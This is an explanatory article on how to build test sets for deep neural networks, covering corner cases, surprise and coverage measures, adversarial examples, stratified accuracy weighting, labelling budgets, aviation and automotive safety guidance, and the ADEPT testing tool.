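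Testers can also imitate rare conditions. For their steering networks, Zhang and colleagues altered road photographs with 15 kinds of degradation, including blur, noise and weather effects. This produces many examples with little effort, but simulated snow may leave out important effects of real snow, such as hidden lane markings.

A more systematic approach is to combine features. Input distribution coverage, the measure by Dola and colleagues, counts combinations of learned features, and the tester chooses how many features to combine at a time. Suppose there are seven features, each divided into five sections. Each of the 21 pairs of features has 25 combinations, for a total of 525. Every image covers one combination from each pair, so a tester needs at least 25 images to cover them all. The true minimum is slightly higher because some overlap is unavoidable, but a few dozen well-chosen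 images could be enough. Covering every combination of three features would take at least 125 images, and covering every combination of all seven would take 78,125.

Covering pairs of features is a sensible start, but a test set that covers every pair can still fail to reveal a fault that needs three conditions at once. A driving network might handle rain at night and a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, yet miss that pedestrian on a rainy night. The features come from a second network, so they may not correspond to anything as recognisable as rain, and some combinations may be impossible.

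A probability model like Wiesbrock's would help testers weigh corner-case failures by how often those cases occur. Suppose that a network fails on 20% of snowy scenes and 1% of all others, and that one scene in 500 is snowy. Its overall failure rate is 1.04%, barely above the 1% it would have without snow. An operational test would hardly reveal the problem, although anyone driving in snow would be at serious risk. A tester who knows the probabilities can test snowy scenes heavily and still calculate the overall rate correctly.

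### Rare in the world and rare inside the network

Many coverage and surprise measures reward unusual neuron outputs, but this does not reliably lead to corner cases, because the measures define "unusual" relative to the training data, which can differ greatly from the world. Night scenes may be rare in service but common in training because developers deliberately added thousands of night photographs. A new car model may be absent from the training data but common on the road a year later.

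The network also discards information. It learns features that help separate its classes, and other information may have little effect on the later layers. A network trained to distinguish cars from faces may produce ordinary outputs for a car on a frozen lake, because separating those classes never required information about what is under the wheels.

Zhang and colleagues found that inputs with unusual neuron outputs can cause fewer failures than random ones. They selected test inputs using the likelihood version of surprise, which favours inputs whose neuron outputs are rare compared with those for the training data. They averaged their results over selections of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, a mean of 125. On four networks that judge whether film reviews are positive, the most surprising reviews caused about nine failures, while random ones caused about 20. When half of the reviews had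 been corrupted, surprise did much better, with 72 failures on one network compared with 35 for random selection.

In 2021, Guerriero and colleagues found something similar with images. On MNIST, the chance of failure rose sharply for digits far from the training data, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, distance did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. So unusual outputs seem to be a better sign of failure when the input is damaged or foreign than when it is a normal photograph of an uncommon scene.

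### Adversarial examples

Testers can make adversarial images with attacks such as PGD and CW. For text, where there are no pixels to adjust, Zhang and colleagues used attacks that replace words. The resulting failure rate answers a different question from an operational test. If $h(x)$ is the network's answer for an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, the two rates are

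$$\text{ordinary}=\Pr\big[h(x)\ne y\big],\qquad \text{worst case}=\Pr\big[\text{some }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\text{ gives }h(x+\delta)\ne y\big].$$

The worst-case error rate can't be lower than the rate on unmodified inputs, because making no change is always allowed. It can be far higher; for example, attacks fooled Yuan and colleagues' networks almost every time. A security team needs to know the worst-case rate, because an attacker picks the worst input available. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better attack might succeed.

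For some products, attacks are part of ordinary use. Malware writers try to evade detection every day, so a realistic sample of a malware detector's inputs would include adversarial ones. A network that sorts holiday photographs may never receive any.

A large number of adversarial failures may have very few causes. Zhang and colleagues tested a digit-recognition network on 10,000 images, half of them altered by three related attacks. Its accuracy was 50%, so it misread nearly every altered digit. They then retrained it with 50 to 200 randomly chosen images from this set added to the training data, and its accuracy on the remaining images rose by an average of 38 percentage points. Since the network already read nearly all the unaltered digits correctly, it must have learned to read about three quarters of the altered ones, from an average of about 60 altered examples. Because so few examples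 corrected thousands of failures, those failures probably came from far fewer faults. However, the altered test images came from the same three attacks, so a different attack might still have succeeded.

Resistance to attacks is a poor guide to natural errors, mainly because attacks and natural changes differ so much in size and kind. An attack may be limited to changing each pixel by a few brightness levels, while dusk can change every pixel by far more. A network could withstand every small alteration of a daylight photograph and still fail to recognise the same street at dusk. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that retraining against attacks did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found. Conversely, a network that any attacker could fool may work reliably for years if nobody attacks it.

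### Choosing inputs when conditions change

Zhang and colleagues' main aim was to find out which selection methods keep working when test data differ from the training data. They compared 15 methods on digits, film reviews, Android apps and steering. Besides the original data, they used five kinds of shift:

- **corrupted**, such as noisy or blurred images;
- **adversarial**;
- **natural**, meaning data from a different collection;
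- **temporal**, meaning data from later years;
- **label**, meaning that the classes occur in different proportions.

Except for the label-shifted sets, each shifted set was meant to contain equal numbers of original and shifted inputs. The table shows how many failures four of the methods found among an average of 125 selected inputs. "Distance surprise" is the version that compares distances to training examples of the same class and of other classes. The temporal row is for the malware detector, and the other rows are for one digit reader.

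| Test data | Random | DeepGini | Distance surprise | Neuron coverage (NC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 51.3 | 59.8 | 2.0 |
| Corrupted | 14.3 | 76.8 | 115.0 | 6.8 |
| Adversarial | 61.3 | 118.3 | 125.0 | 1.8 |
| Natural | 9.5 | 69.0 | 119.8 | 13.0 |
| Label | 1.8 | 46.8 | 55.3 | 1.0 |
| Temporal | 2.8 | 55.8 | 120.0 | 11.5 |

The order of the methods changed little from one shift to another. Distance surprise was in the statistically best group in 21 of the 22 classification settings, and the uncertainty measures usually came next. On adversarial digits, NC found only 1.8 failures even though half of the available images were failures, so it must have picked almost only unaltered digits.

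For steering, NC had the opposite effect. It was in the best group in six of eight settings and found 66 failures on average, compared with 38 for random selection. Both figures are somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues averaged over several definitions of failure, one of which counts almost any deviation from the correct angle. This is still some of the best evidence for using NC to pick tests, but it comes from one dataset. On film reviews, NC found about two failures, compared with 20 for random selection.

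The results for distance surprise look too good. On the unaltered film reviews, 96% of its picks were failures, compared with 51% for DeepGini. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its preference for inputs near the boundary, but a network should be wrong only about half the time on inputs exactly between two classes, and DeepGini's picks failed at about that rate. With only two possible answers, anyone who could identify wrong ones this reliably without labels could correct them by switching to the other answer. The calculation may have used the correct label where it should have used the network's answer, which would automatically make wrong answers look surprising. Uncertainty found more failures than distance surprise in the 2021 experiments by Guerriero and colleagues, and on MNIST in those by Byun and colleagues, so it is the safer choice until somebody repeats the comparison.

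Methods that found more failures did not always find more faults. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters, much as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did. On the unaltered film reviews, distance surprise found about 120 failures in two clusters, while random selection found 20 failures in three or four. A method called DAT did best, with 33 failures in about seven clusters. It picks uncertain inputs from those that resemble the training data and random inputs from the rest.

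Geometric diversity did no better than random selection here, although it had predicted faults better than any coverage criterion in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' study. Averaged over all 30 settings, it found 3.95 clusters and random selection found 4.01. This weakens the case for choosing small test sets by diversity alone, but the cluster counts contain errors. In one malware setting, several methods have more clusters than failures, and one steering result is negative, both of which are impossible.

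Inputs that expose failures distort estimates of accuracy. Random selection misjudged a classifier's accuracy by about two percentage points on average, DeepGini by more than 30 and distance surprise by 73. DeepEST was off by 23 points, but Zhang and colleagues apparently left out its correction. On one digit classifier with 95% accuracy, 38 of DeepEST's 125 picks were failures. That gives a raw accuracy of 70%, about 25 points too low, which nearly matches the 25.6-point error they report. Their result therefore isn't evidence against DeepEST with the correction applied.

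| Kind of input | How testers obtain it | What it reveals best | What it tends to miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Random sample from service, or from a probability model | Failure rate in service, common faults | Rare conditions, later changes | 1.9 failures in 200 digits (Guerriero and colleagues) |
| Boundary | Low confidence, small margin, search between classes | Uncertain distinctions, changes after retraining | Confident errors | 44.6 failures in 200 digits, same network, mostly low-confidence picks (Guerriero and colleagues) |
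| Corner | Reported failures, simulated conditions, combinations of features | Faults tied to rare conditions | How often they matter, conditions nobody thought of | Random failures rose from 1.0 to 14.3 in 125 when half the digits were corrupted (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Adversarial | Attacks that search for a harmful change | Security, worst-case behaviour | Most natural errors | Random failures rose from 1.0 to 61.3 in 125 when half the digits were attacked (Zhang and colleagues) |

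## How to put a test set together

Kim and colleagues argue for including all four kinds of input in a test set, but they don't test this advice or say what proportion of the set each kind should make up. A team with a budget for 1,000 labels would still have to decide whether 950 of the inputs should be ordinary photographs, or only 250.

A random sample of the inputs a product receives in service is already a mixed set, containing nominal, boundary and corner inputs in the proportions in which they occur. This is the best mix available for some purposes, but it wastes most of the labels for others.

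### The mix depends on the purpose

Inputs that are good for finding failures can be poor for estimating accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues tested steering networks, picking inputs by neuron coverage (NC) exposed the most failures but gave the worst estimate of accuracy, off by 20 percentage points on average. Random picks were off by 1.6 points. A team that wants to estimate reliability therefore needs inputs that represent normal use, or a way to correct for the ones that don't.

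A team that wants to repair the network needs failures, so it should look mainly among boundary and corner inputs. When it finds a failure, it should collect similar inputs before retraining. Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on most of one cluster of failures at a time, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues had done. Accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose by 67 to 87 points on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 16 to 32 points on other clusters.

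However, retraining on failures alone can lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues retrained the malware detector on only the 50 to 200 apps that each method had selected. Distance surprise had picked almost only misclassified apps, and retraining on those lowered accuracy on the remaining apps by 23 points in the pool with apps from 2018 and by 28 points in the pool with apps from 2019. Random picks raised it slightly in both. Retraining on apps picked by a measure of feature diversity also lowered accuracy by about 14 points, although only about four of them were failures, so an unrepresentative selection can apparently do harm even with few failures in it. Coverage did fairly well. Averaged over all 30 settings, retraining raised accuracy by 4.4 points with inputs picked by NC and 4.3 with *k*-multisection coverage (KMNC), compared with 4.0 for random picks.

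To catch regressions, meaning errors that a new version of the network introduces, a team should run the same inputs through both versions. Suppose a network is right about 97.5% of the time, and retraining changes its answers to 15 of 1,000 stored inputs, ten from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Accuracy has dropped by half a percentage point, and the tester can look at the ten inputs to see what went wrong. If each version were tested on a fresh random sample instead, the two results would typically differ by about 0.7 percentage points through chance alone, which could easily hide the drop. Boundary inputs should make up a large share of the stored set because their answers change most readily.

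A team worried about attackers needs adversarial examples, which require little new labeling. A slightly altered photograph keeps the original's label as long as it still shows the same thing, so the team mainly needs computing time and a person to check a sample of the results.

### Weighting the results

Suppose that a team sorts a product's inputs into three groups, which statisticians call strata, and measures the network's accuracy on each:

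| Stratum | Share of use | Accuracy | Failures per 10,000 inputs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 95% | 99% | 95 |
| Boundary | 4% | 80% | 80 |
| Corner | 1% | 50% | 50 |

To estimate accuracy in use, the team multiplies each stratum's accuracy $a_h$ by its share of use $W_h$ and adds up the results:

$$A=\sum_h W_h a_h=0.95\times0.99+0.04\times0.80+0.01\times0.50=97.75\%.$$

On a test set with the three kinds in equal numbers, the network's accuracy would be the plain average of the three accuracies, 76.3%. That figure is correct for the test set, but users will never meet that mixture of inputs. Anyone who took it for accuracy in use would expect the network to fail on nearly one input in four, when it actually fails on about one in 44.

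The weighted accuracy depends on the share of each kind of input in use. The team can measure the boundary share without labels by running the network on recorded inputs and counting those with a small margin. It has to repeat this after retraining, because the boundary moves. It has to estimate the share of corner cases from records of conditions such as weather and time of day, or from a probability model like Wiesbrock's. If corner cases made up 2% of use instead of 1%, and nominal inputs 94%, the weighted accuracy would be 97.26%.

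Each input should also belong to only one stratum, although the kinds overlap. A simple rule is to count an input from a rare condition as a corner case, any other input with a small margin as a boundary input, and the rest as nominal. The tests in each stratum must be a random sample of the inputs of that kind that occur in service. If a tester makes boundary inputs by blending photographs of cars and faces, the network's accuracy on them can't stand in for the 80% in the table, because the network won't receive such pictures in service.

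Adversarial examples usually can't be weighted by their share of use, because how often they occur depends on whether anyone attacks the product. How often they succeed depends on the attacker's method and the size of the changes allowed. If the network got 5% of adversarial images right, it would score 58.5% on a test set with equal quarters of all four kinds. A stronger attack would lower this score even though nothing had changed for ordinary users. It is clearer to report 97.75% for ordinary use and, separately, 5% under a named attack with a stated limit on the changes. A separate figure is useful even for a malware detector, which faces real attacks every day, because attackers change their methods.

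### What a run without failures supports

Now suppose that a better network passes all $n$ tests in a random sample of nominal inputs. If its true failure rate on nominal inputs is $\theta$, the probability of this result is $(1-\theta)^n$. The usual upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a run without failures would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

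The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Passing 300 tests supports a failure rate below about 1%, and passing 1,000 supports one below about 0.3%. The network would have to pass about 30,000 tests to support a rate below one in 10,000. A single failure among the $n$ tests raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

The bound applies only to the stratum the tests came from. In the example, nominal inputs make up 95% of use. If the team tested only these, 1,000 passes would still be compatible with a 5.3% failure rate in use, because the network might fail on every boundary and corner input.

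The tests must also be independent of one another. A thousand consecutive frames from one video are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand separate photographs. If developers retrain the network on the tests it failed and run the same tests again until it passes them all, the bound no longer holds, and they need a new sample.

The calculation doesn't use coverage, so two random samples of 1,000 give the same bound even if one activates far more neurons. If the tester picks the inputs for their coverage instead of at random, the formula doesn't apply.

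### Dividing 1,000 labels

With $n_h$ labels in stratum $h$, the typical error of the weighted estimate is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,a_h(1-a_h)}{n_h}}.$$

This error is smallest when each stratum gets labels in proportion to $W_h\sqrt{a_h(1-a_h)}$. The accuracies aren't known beforehand, but rough values from a small trial or an earlier version of the network are good enough. The table compares this split with one for a team that mainly wants to find faults to repair. The second split is one reasonable choice among many; no formula determines it.

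| | Estimating reliability | Finding faults to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal labels | 818 | 200 |
| Boundary labels | 139 | 300 |
| Corner labels | 43 | 300 |
| Kept back for inputs similar to the failures found | 0 | 200 |
| Expected failures, before using the labels kept back | 57 | 212 |
| Typical error of the accuracy estimate | 0.37 points | 0.68 points |

A simple random sample of 1,000 would have a typical error of 0.47 points and contain about 22 failures. The repair split yields more than nine times as many failures and, with weighting, still gives a usable estimate of accuracy. The 200 reserved labels should not be included in that estimate, because the team will use them on inputs chosen because they resemble failures.

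The 76.3% was misleading because the average was unweighted, not because of the inputs chosen. Equal thirds also work much better when the average is weighted. Their typical error is then 0.53 points, and they contain about 237 failures.

The repair split also has a weakness. Nominal inputs cause 95 of every 225 failures in use, more than either of the other strata, but 200 nominal labels will reveal only about two failures. A corner label is 50 times as likely to reveal a failure, yet repairing all the corner cases would raise accuracy in use by only half a percentage point. A team that cares about the number of users affected should probably move labels back to nominal inputs after the first round of repairs, unless its corner cases are dangerous.

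The table counts failures rather than faults, and many of the 150 failures expected in the corner stratum may share a cause. To find more distinct faults, the team should spread its corner labels over many conditions. With 300 labels, it could test 30 conditions ten times each. If a fault made the network fail on 20% of the inputs in one of those conditions, ten tests would have an 89% chance of revealing it.

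### Where coverage helps

Coverage is useful for deciding how to spread those labels. Suppose that a team describes road scenes by combinations of weather, light and road type, and that its test set reaches 570 of 600 nominal combinations but only 10 of 40 corner ones. Total coverage is 91% (580 of 640), which obscures the difference between 95% for nominal scenes and 25% for corner scenes. If the team reports the two separately, it can see the gap and use the list of 30 missing corner combinations to choose what to photograph next. It should remove from the count any that are impossible.

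Kim and colleagues likewise advise developers to choose meaningful, achievable coverage targets instead of pursuing 100%. In ordinary software, that may mean testing only the critical functions. For networks, they suggest concentrating on the neurons or layers responsible for faulty behaviour, though they say researchers still need to find out what this would miss.

Coverage is also useful for tracking one test set as it grows, because adding inputs can't lower either coverage or the number of faults revealed. A team could record how many new combinations each batch of 100 inputs reaches and how many new faults it exposes. If several batches reach no new combinations, the team should collect its inputs somewhere else. If the measure is neuron-based, retraining the network will change the old test set's score, so the team has to recalculate it before judging what the new inputs added.

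Reporting coverage by layer, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or by feature preserves details that a single total would hide. Features are usually more helpful to someone collecting inputs. A photographer can act on "no pedestrians in dark clothes at night" but wouldn't know what to look for if told that tests hadn't reached a section of the output range of a neuron in the ninth layer.

### What official guidance asks of test data

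Carmakers can turn to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (first edition, December 2024). It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle, from safety analysis, requirements and design through verification and validation to maintenance.

ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Developers instead have to build an assurance argument for each project, a reasoned case with evidence that the system is safe enough. ISO's document focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A developer could presumably offer a coverage score as evidence, but would have to explain how it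 relates to safety.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), by five engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, turns the ISO guidance into measurable requirements, such as a minimum number of different traffic lights, or set amounts of driving in different countries, kinds of weather and light. It also describes how to plan data collection so that the cars cover as many of the required combinations of conditions as possible in as few kilometres as possible. This kind of coverage concerns road conditions and requires no access to a network's neurons.

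Requirements can also come from studying what might go wrong. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that under the ISO guidance, developers derive dataset requirements from the AI system's safety requirements, and revise the data collection and the tests when a safety analysis finds new problems. For matters not specific to vehicles, ISO refers readers to reports published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), including ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 on the robustness of neural networks.

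Aviation guidance comes closer to the four-kind advice. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", how they selected and labelled their data, and whether the data are representative. EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system, but it doesn't give proportions for the different conditions either.

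EASA's latest technical guidance is Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, which follows Issue 2 of March 2024. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation.

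### What hinders practitioners

Many teams struggle with steps more basic than choosing a coverage measure. *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* drew on 87 survey responses and interviews with seven senior practitioners, and found significant concerns about collecting test data, running tests and analysing results. *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers about testing systems that keep changing. According to Kao and colleagues' summary of those interviews, developers find existing measures and tools hard to adopt because each works differently, few fit into the software they already use, and some have no public code.

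The preparation also differs from one measure to another, and some of it takes a lot of computation. A team would have to train 2,040 networks to follow DeepCrime's procedure for 101 mutants.

Kao and colleagues wrote ADEPT to automate much of this work. A tester names the measure, the network and the test inputs in one command, and ADEPT does the preparation, calculates the score and writes a report with the settings and running times. It covers the main neuron-based criteria, two versions of surprise, input distribution coverage, boundary coverage and two kinds of mutation testing. It can also store neuron ranges, mutants and other intermediate results, so checking a second test set takes much less time than checking the first.

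That would make it practical to run ADEPT separately on the nominal, boundary and corner parts of a test set, and again after each new batch of inputs. For neuron-based measures, the tester can also leave out chosen layers to get a score for each layer in turn. To decide what to collect next, a team needs a list of the regions that the tests missed, but the report Kao and colleagues describe contains a score instead. ADEPT's default settings make it easier to start but may not suit a particular network.

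Kao and colleagues did not examine whether any of the scores predict faults. ADEPT does not include Neural Coverage (NLC), and its measures that need access to the network work only with networks built in Keras, a programming library. Kim and colleagues ran their experiments in PyTorch, another library, so ADEPT could not calculate neuron-based scores for their networks without converting them first.
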